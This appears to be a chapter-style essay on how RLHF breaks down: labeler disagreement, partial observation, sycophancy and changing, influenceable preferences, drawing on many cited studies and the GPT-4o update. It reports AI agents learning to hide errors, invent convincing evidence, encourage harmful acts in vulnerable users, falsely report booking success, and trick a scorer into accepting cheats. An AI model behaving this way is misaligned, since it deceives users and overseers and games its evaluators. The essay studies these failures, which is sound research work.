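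Suppose a user asks why a program keeps crashing. Half the labelers are experienced programmers who want only the corrected line, and half are beginners who want a full tutorial. The table shows how valuable four possible answers are to each group, with 10 as the best.

| Answer | Value to experienced programmers | Value to beginners | Average value | Average chance of being preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
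| Corrected line only | 10 | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| Full tutorial | 0 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Partial explanation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 67% |
| Link to the manual | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |

The partial explanation wins because it is every labeler's second choice. With unlimited comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model gives it a score of about 0.53, the corrected line and the tutorial 0 each, and the link −0.53. Training then pushes the chatbot toward an answer worth 2 out of 10 to everyone. Each labeler in this example is perfectly rational and consistent, so the fault comes from combining their preferences into one score.

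If the partial explanation were worth 9 to both groups instead of 2, it would be the best answer, but every labeler would still make the same choices, because comparisons record which answer is better but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, no algorithm can recover the average value of each answer from such comparisons alone. Some labeling systems do record strength of preference. Lambert notes that Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale, but training reduced each rating to a choice between the two answers.

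Hidden context can also hurt a minority. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from mostly high-income students. Most of these students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot mentions it less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose information they need to pay for college. The paper also warns that serving whoever has the strongest preferences could be dangerous.

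Another problem, known from voting theory, is that people may gain by misreporting their preferences under a Borda count. An experienced programmer who wants the corrected line to win could pretend to dislike the partial explanation. Paid labelers have little reason to do this, but users whose feedback trains a product might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for hidden context in Anthropic's comparisons, in which labelers judged some answers on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a chatbot. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52 percent of the time. The rate was 4 percent for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25 percent for one trained on both.

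As a remedy, the researchers proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. A wide range suggests that people judged the answer by different standards. When they scored each answer by the low end of its range, one version of the model preferred the harmful answer only 13 percent of the time. It predicted helpfulness labels with 66 percent accuracy, compared with 68 percent for the standard model.

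InstructGPT's success resolves only part of this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if hidden context affects every answer's value in the same random way, a standard reward model does rank answers by their average value, which covers ordinary carelessness. But when groups want different things, a high preference rate is weak evidence that the model serves them well. In the programming example, every labeler prefers the partial explanation to the link, so a chatbot that switched from the link to the explanation would win every comparison while giving everyone an answer worth 2 out of 10.

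### What labelers can't see

A scripted teacher has access to the full state of the simulation, but someone judging an AI assistant may see only a log or a final message. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns from such a person. They assumed that the person follows the Bradley-Terry model but replaces each option's true return with an estimate based on the visible evidence $o$:

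$$\hat{G}(o) = \sum_{s} B(s \mid o)\, G(s)$$

$G(s)$ is the true return of a sequence of events $s$, and $B(s \mid o)$ is how likely the person thinks that sequence is after seeing $o$. The person is therefore as rational as the standard model requires, but has less information.

In one example, an agent installs software and the person judging it sees only a log. The agent can use a command that hides error messages. If the log shows nothing about the installation, the person can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried, failed and hid the error.

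Suppose, for illustration, that a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −6, and skipping the installation 0. Installation succeeds half the time, and the log of a success looks the same whether or not the agent was hiding errors. The last two columns show how good each behavior looks to someone who thinks a silent log has a 10 or 90 percent chance of hiding a failure.

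| Behavior | True average value | Apparent value at 10% suspicion | Apparent value at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −0.6 | −5.4 |

Feedback from a trusting person trains the agent to hide errors, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. Hiding errors is rewarded until the person's suspicion reaches about 83 percent. Too much suspicion can cause a different fault, overjustification, in which the agent makes its work look good by doing something that serves the user less well, such as printing long logs the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting recounting last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next step.

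"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that the learned behavior must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both if three conditions hold: the person always sees the same thing in the same situation, comparisons are unlimited, and the behavior that looks best is not among those that are truly best. More labels can't help, because the theorem already assumes an unlimited number.

Telling the learning algorithm what the person saw and believed can help. In four small simulations, standard RLHF never found the best behavior, while an algorithm with this information found it in three. The researchers attributed one of those successes to luck. The information isn't always enough, because if two kinds of success produce identical logs, the feedback of a person who sees only the logs can't show whether they value one more. A developer would also have to know what each labeler believed.

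Labelers also can't see what will happen after a conversation ends. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this with chatbots that advised shoppers. The shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about product features only by asking the chatbot, which had a table of them. A larger language model played the shopper and judged pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each task. In one version it judged them as soon as the conversation ended, and in the other it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the purchased television really had 8K resolution.

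The researchers then tested one chatbot of each kind on 200 real participants in the shopping task. They scored a purchase that didn't meet the requirement as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase as up to 1, depending on how close it came to the cheapest suitable option.

| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on judgments after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
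| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on buyers' choices to return the product | 64% | 23% |

Someone who collected only the first rating would have thought the two chatbots equally good. So a high preference rate doesn't resolve the concern about partial observation when the people measuring success have the same limited view as the labelers. The study is limited evidence about RLHF in practice, because a language model produced its training labels and participants chose from a few set questions with prewritten replies.

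The result also complicates the idea that people judge a clip by regret, which partly depends on how good the future looks at the end of the clip. A walking robot's prospects depend on its position and speed, but a shopper's expectations depend on what the chatbot said, so the chatbot can learn to raise those expectations instead of improving the purchase.

### Answers that persuade

A chatbot can also change a labeler's mind about evidence the labeler can see. One form of this is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It became widely known after a 2025 update to ChatGPT. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested whether human preferences encourage it.

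"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to describe how the two answers in each of 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. It then fitted a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices from those features. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the strongest predictors, though labelers also favored truthful answers. The preference for agreement was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of preference by more than about 6 percentage points.

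Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 common misconceptions and tested the reward model used to train Anthropic's chatbot Claude 2. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a brief correction 95 percent of the time. This comparison exaggerates the bias toward agreement, because the brief correction gave no explanation and the persuasive answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time.

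Crowdworkers also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers didn't hold the misconceptions and had no reason to feel flattered. Their mistakes suggest that people can prefer a false answer because it is convincing, even if it doesn't please them. The workers also had no internet access, which made the answers harder to check.

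Some kinds of sycophancy increased during reinforcement learning against the Claude 2 reward model, but using that model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced others. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested persuasion more directly by comparing people's judgments with known correct answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult problem.

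The researchers then recruited 35 people with experience of reading and question-answering and 10 students who knew Python. Each group judged model outputs for 250 questions, from before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had produced them. Readers had three minutes per question. Programmers had ten and could run their own tests. The researchers paid bonuses for correct judgments. The last column of the table shows the share of wrong answers that people accepted, counting only questions that both models got wrong.

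| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

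People approved of the trained models' answers more often, although the models had barely become more accurate. In the first reading experiment, people ended up wrong more than half the time. The trained models' arguments were more consistent and included more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests that the evaluators wrote.

Models trained on actual correctness misled people much less, so the problem probably came from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning in general. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so the three-minute limit left labelers little chance to check an argument against the whole text. With more time or better tools, they might have caught more of the errors.

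InstructGPT's gains in accuracy show that labels can make a model more truthful, but Wen and colleagues found that approval rose with almost no gain in accuracy. The difference may depend on whether labelers can check the answer. They can often notice when a summary of a short text adds something that isn't in it, but they can't check every claim about a passage they haven't had time to read.

### Where the sycophancy comes from

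Two studies from late 2026 question how much sycophancy comes from preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models at successive stages of training, using three tests. Before preference training, developers had taught each model to imitate example answers. By the end of that stage, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

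On the test of agreement with users' opinions, one model's score rose most during training on verifiable rewards, from 82 to 93.5 percent. Labelers did not supply those rewards, so their judgments are not the only possible cause of a shift toward agreement.

The evidence doesn't entirely rule out an effect from preferences, however. Yang and colleagues also scored the preferred and rejected answers in the models' preference data using an internal pattern of activity associated with sycophancy, and preferred answers scored higher for all three models. Many of the example answers came from larger models that had themselves gone through preference training, so labelers' tastes could have influenced the earlier stage indirectly. Lambert also notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Studies of open models are therefore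 a weak test of how human labelers affect a model.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 versions of models from five families. Models trained only to predict text rarely dropped a stated answer when a user objected, but every version with further training did. Yang and colleagues found high rates of a similar behavior even in models without further training. The two teams used different tests, and models trained only to predict text often produce malformed replies, which makes their behavior in conversation hard to measure.

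Both studies are consistent with the finding that labelers somewhat favor agreement, but they weaken the inference that a sycophantic chatbot must have learned this behavior from labelers.

### What a control benchmark could have shown

Researchers could have used control benchmarks to study disagreement among labelers with little extra work. All six simulated teachers in the 2021 robot benchmark B-Pref used the same programmed reward. Researchers could instead have had one teacher score a walker by speed and another by steadiness, trained a single reward model on both teachers' preferences, and measured how well the resulting gait scored by each teacher's standard.

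Partial observation is also easy to simulate. Lang and colleagues used a simulated person in their experiments, and a robot benchmark could limit a teacher to judging what one camera shows. The 2017 researchers made the comparison between people and the synthetic oracle fairer by dropping the torque penalty, but they gave up a chance to measure what happens when labelers can't see part of the goal.

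Persuasion is harder to anticipate from control benchmarks, where a walking robot can exploit a bad camera angle but can't invent a quotation. A simulated teacher can still reproduce the problem once researchers know what fools people. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough human labels for the programming task, so they used a program that ran only two simple tests to provide the reward. They designed it after watching students, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Training against this scripted teacher produced code that fooled real people. A benchmark with a similarly limited teacher could have revealed the danger earlier, but only if someone had first watched how people check code.

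## The assumption of a fixed environment

A chatbot that persuades a labeler has changed the mind of the person whose judgment should measure it. The walking robot can't do that to a programmed score. "Fixed environment" is a loose name for this difference, since it covers three separate claims:

- The task's rules don't change. The same action in the same situation has the same chance of each result, however long training lasts.
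- The judge's preferences don't change. Behavior that earns a high score today would earn it next month.
- The agent can't affect the judge or the scoring. It can raise its score only by behaving in ways that the standard rewards.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. If a labeler gets stricter after fifty answers, their preferences have changed, even if only because they are tired. An agent that hides an error message affects the labeler's verdict without changing their preferences.

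### A simulator where all three hold

The simulated walker can act on its world only by setting its six torques. Its reward code stays the same throughout training, and the walker's movements can't change it. The walker may exploit a flaw in the physics, but it is then using fixed rules in a way the designers didn't expect.

Lambert uses a simpler case, a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F. The thermostat controls when the heater runs but not how fast the room warms. He writes that standard reinforcement learning treats the reward as "a static piece of the environment", meaning that the agent's designer can't change it. On a benchmark, the agent can't change it either, and researchers rarely had reason to say so.

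A scripted teacher preserves all this because it uses the same code, but a human teacher doesn't. The people training the simulated dog changed their standards as it improved, and the robot hand that hovered in front of the camera won approval because of how it looked to its evaluators. So by 2017, two of the claims had already failed in simulated control tasks when people judged the behavior.

### One answer at a time

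Language-model training did not simply copy the walker's setup. This table adapts Lambert's comparison of standard reinforcement learning with RLHF:

| | Standard reinforcement learning | RLHF for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A random policy | A pretrained language model |
| Source of the reward | The environment | A learned model of preferences |
| One action | A single move, such as a set of torques | A whole answer |
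| What the action leads to | A new state | Usually nothing, since the next prompt comes from a dataset |
| When the reward arrives | Often at every step | Once, for the whole answer |
| Length of an episode | Many steps | Often one |

The walker trains for the highest expected return, a sum of rewards over many steps. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the goal in RLHF is only to find the policy π that achieves

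$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x, y)\big]$$

with $r_\theta$ as the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The sum over time has gone, along with the state that each action used to produce.

This is the bandit setup that translation researchers were already using. Kaufmann and colleagues note that developers can also describe the task as a sequence in which each token, or fragment of a word, is an action. The next state is then just the text so far plus the new token, so the model has no unknown rules to discover. This is much of the bandit version's appeal.

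Rating each answer on its own leaves out the user's reply. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help planning a trip and doesn't mention a budget. If the chatbot guesses the budget, a labeler gives the plan a 6, but the user then has to correct it, and the next answer gets a 5. If the chatbot asks about the budget, the question gets a 4 and the next answer gets a 9. Asking scores 13 over two turns and guessing scores 11, but training on single answers rewards guessing.

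*Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) attributes most language models' trouble planning long conversations to the single-turn approach. According to the paper, the simplest way to train on dialogue is to use only the last turn, with the earlier turns as context. The model can then use the conversation so far, but it doesn't learn how its answer affects later turns. A labeler who considered those effects when scoring would partly correct this, a possibility Knox's group raised in 2023.

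An experiment in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025) illustrates the harm that assuming a fixed environment can do. Language models played users with different personas, and another model judged after five turns whether each user was satisfied. The best system used these judgments to choose a balance between helpfulness and harmlessness for each persona. Optimizing each reply separately could make the conversation worse, because replies that were acceptable on their own did harm over five turns. No people took part, so the experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does.

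Researchers have since moved toward longer episodes. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) compares whole conversations because the effect of a reply may not be apparent right away, and *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) surveys several such methods. Lambert's table, in the November 2026 edition, still describes RLHF as "often single-step".

Language-model researchers introduced the simplification of ignoring later consequences. It can't have come from control research, where teaching a simulated robot to walk largely means accounting for such consequences, as when a long stride ends in a fall.

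### Which version of a person should count

Longer episodes create a new difficulty, because a conversation can change what the user wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extended the Markov decision process to cover this. Their version adds a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the transition rule now gives the chance of each next θ as well as each next state:

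$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

The same event can therefore get different scores from the same person at different times, and someone has to decide which score counts.

Their main example involves a man called Bob. At each step, an AI system either shows him conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. Ordinary Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and showing conspiracy theories at −100, even for times when he would be a conspiracy theorist. When he is a conspiracy theorist, he scores doing nothing at −100 and showing more theories at 100.

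Over five steps, starting with ordinary Bob, the totals are:

| Whose scores count | Never show theories | Always show theories | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 50 | −500 | Never |
| Bob as he is at each step | 50 | −100 + 4 × 100 = 300 | Always |
| Bob as he is at the end | 50 | 500 | Always |

Scoring by the current Bob favors the manipulative policy once $H$ reaches 3, because over $H$ steps that policy gets $100H - 200$ points and the harmless one gets $10H$. This happens even though scoring by the current Bob sounds the fairest, since he is the one having the experience. Scoring by the final Bob favors the manipulative policy even over one step, by 100 points to 10.

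The rule in the first row of the table also has faults, though it looks like the safe choice. If the system first meets Bob when he already believes the theories, following the rule means keeping him that way. In another of the paper's examples, Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but the life would make him miserable. A system that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though Derek rates every step at −10 once he is a poet.

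Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges when tired and wants them when energized, with exactly the same scores as the two Bobs. Many people would approve of the nudge but object to the conspiracy theories. No rule that uses only the scores and the transition probabilities can give both verdicts.

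Mathematically, the designer can treat Bob's state of mind as another part of the environment. The rule that conspiracy theories make him a believer never changes, so ordinary reinforcement learning applies if the state includes his mind. But the designer still has to choose whose scores to use, and the obvious choice, Bob as he is at that moment, leads to manipulation after three steps.

Another reply is that ordinary Bob's −100 is too mild. If he hates the idea, he could rate it at −1,000, and five steps of conspiracy theories would then total −600. But the other Bob could raise his own rating to 1,000, which would bring the total to 3,000. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, with two versions of one person exaggerating their ratings to outweigh each other.

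They examined eight scoring rules in all, and each either could lead to unwanted influence or was too cautious to be of much use. One rule permits a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as doing nothing. For Bob this leaves only inaction, although the rule can permit more in easier cases, such as helping someone who is stuck between two careers and would be happier in either. The examples are deliberately tiny and assume that the designer knows every version's scores, so they prove that these failures are possible but don't show how common they are.

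### How far ahead training looks

In Bob's case, training on single answers looks like a safeguard, because under the current-Bob rule a system that looks one step ahead would not try to influence him. Carroll and colleagues agree that a short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and makes slow influence less worthwhile. But a system with a short horizon can also miss later harms. Clickbait gets attention now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one that looks further may not. Carroll and colleagues mention that YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason.

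Standard RLHF doesn't fit neatly into either case. If a step is a whole turn of conversation, training optimizes only one step ahead. If a step is a token, the labeler judges at the end, after any flattery or false confidence in the answer has had its effect, which is close to scoring by the final Bob. Carroll and colleagues concede that the second reading is "somewhat stretching the interpretation of preference changes". But it explains how a one-answer episode can reward persuasion, since the persuading and judging both happen within the episode.

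### Training on approval from simulated users

Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, who co-wrote that analysis, then helped test the idea on language models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and the team trained it on the most strongly rated conversations. The next round used the updated model and new ratings. Conversations lasted one or two turns.

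Other language models played the users. The team wrote their instructions so that in each setting the users would approve of something they shouldn't:

| Setting | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | To report success, or talk the user out of booking |
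| Advice about a risky choice | A pleasant experience soon after taking the risk | To play down the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in a different family of models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Most people presumably don't want a therapist to encourage their worst ideas, so the team repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of susceptible users. When 2 percent of users were susceptible, the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully toward them and appropriately toward the rest. The user descriptions hinted that some people were easily convinced, but the result held when the team removed any statement that they were gullible.

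Harm aimed at the 2 percent of users who are susceptible is hard to find. A tester who read 100 random conversations would have a 13 percent chance of finding none from a susceptible user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed no difference from the original model even when every user was susceptible, and they showed none when only 2 percent were.

Williams and colleagues also tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved scores on standard tests. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes, but the chatbot learned to steer people away from booking instead.

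The study provides more evidence about the agent's effect on its judge than about changing preferences. The simulated users rated the same way throughout, and the chatbot learned what each kind of user rewarded. In the booking task, it earned higher ratings by hiding evidence. It benefited from changing what a user did, and therefore how that user felt later, only in the advice setting, a setup the team calls unrealistic. The team had expected longer conversations to make manipulation worse, but in trials of up to ten steps, training was too unstable to show an increase.

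The largest weakness is the lack of real users. The team argues that testing on people would be expensive and ethically doubtful, and that the result matters even if only a small minority rates chatbots this way. That is reasonable for the claim that such training can go wrong, but how often it would go wrong in a product depends on how real people use the thumbs-up button.

### The GPT-4o update

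Some evidence on that came a few months later from ChatGPT. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and on April 28 the company began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how memory worked, and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably increased the sycophancy because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. It also saw cases in which memory, the information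 ChatGPT keeps about a user, added to the effect, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

The model passed most of its checks before release:

- Automated tests, including those of behavior, generally looked good. None of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy as such.

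The company released the model anyway because users in the trial had responded well to it, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. Some of these signals were the same kind that had just been used in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well on them.

All three claims about a fixed environment bear on this episode, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. The clearest failure is that the model could raise its ratings by pleasing people as well as by helping them. The task had also changed. OpenAI says that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, so an agreeable answer could do more harm than when OpenAI designed its tests. There is less evidence that users' preferences changed. OpenAI's first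 statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused on short-term feedback and not allowed enough for how people's interactions with the chatbot develop over time. Users may have enjoyed the flattery at first and then tired of it, but they may also never have wanted it and not yet noticed it.

This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it includes no experiment that removed only the ratings. But the people who could see the training runs judged that approval data contributed to a fault in a product with real users.

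### When the scorer is a program

Replacing the human judge with an automatic check removes flattery, but it doesn't guarantee that agents can't influence the scoring. According to Greenblatt's summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the evaluation group METR and the research organization Redwood Research reported in August 2026 that AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had tried to trick the scorer into accepting cheats.

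The walker's scorer was also a program, but the walker could only set six torques, so none of its actions could affect the reward code, however capable it became. An agent that writes and runs software may have such an action, and its designers have to build the barrier that a physics simulator provides by default.

### Fresh feedback as a remedy

Christiano and colleagues, who brought preference learning to these benchmarks, recommended collecting human feedback throughout training. After describing the Pong agent that rallied forever, they wrote that feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically". They asked for labels at a rate inversely proportional to the time elapsed, so the period from one million to two million steps would get about as many labels as the period from two million to four million. This schedule gave the reward model a good start and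 still let it adapt when the agent reached new situations.

Collecting labels repeatedly was meant to handle an agent whose behavior changes, and it does this well. It can also follow a judge whose preferences drift, provided that new labels count for more than old ones. It helps much less when the agent influences its judge. Williams and colleagues collected new ratings in every round, and the manipulation grew, because a user who has been won over gives sincere approval. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about retraining a reward model. In their example, once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, a new survey will show that he wants more of them.

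A frozen reward model has roughly the opposite strengths. It goes out of date, and a language model can exploit its errors, but nobody reads the answers while training runs, so there is no one to persuade. The batch labeling that language-model teams adopted after 2019 therefore limits how quickly a model can learn to influence its labelers. The model also usually has no information about individual paid labelers. As Williams and colleagues point out, it can learn what persuades labelers on average but can't adapt to one of them, whereas a user's messages reveal a good deal about the person who will rate the answer. Switching from labelers to users removes that protection but provides free, constantly renewed feedback.

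### What control can explain

Most of these failures would arise in any system trained on approval. Recommender systems trained on clicks have promoted clickbait, and their reward, like the chatbots', depends on a person's reaction. Williams and colleagues identify imperfect feedback, rather than any one training method, as the root cause, and they got similar results in early experiments with a different algorithm. Even if researchers had never simulated a walking robot, a company that trained a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings would still have been rewarding it for pleasing users.

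Control benchmarks are a more plausible source of the gaps in testing, because a scripted teacher doesn't change and can't be persuaded. But control research also produced the warnings, including Knox and Stone's description of human reward as a moving target and the experiment with the virtual dog, so anyone who assumed a fixed judge was overlooking part of the same literature.

The GPT-4o trial also resembles a control benchmark in that similar signals helped to train the model and to approve it. This overlap is harmless on a benchmark, where the score defines success, but users of a product can like an answer that is bad for them. However, internet companies were choosing designs by counting clicks long before anyone trained a chatbot, so OpenAI's reliance on a user trial could as easily have come from that practice as from control benchmarks.
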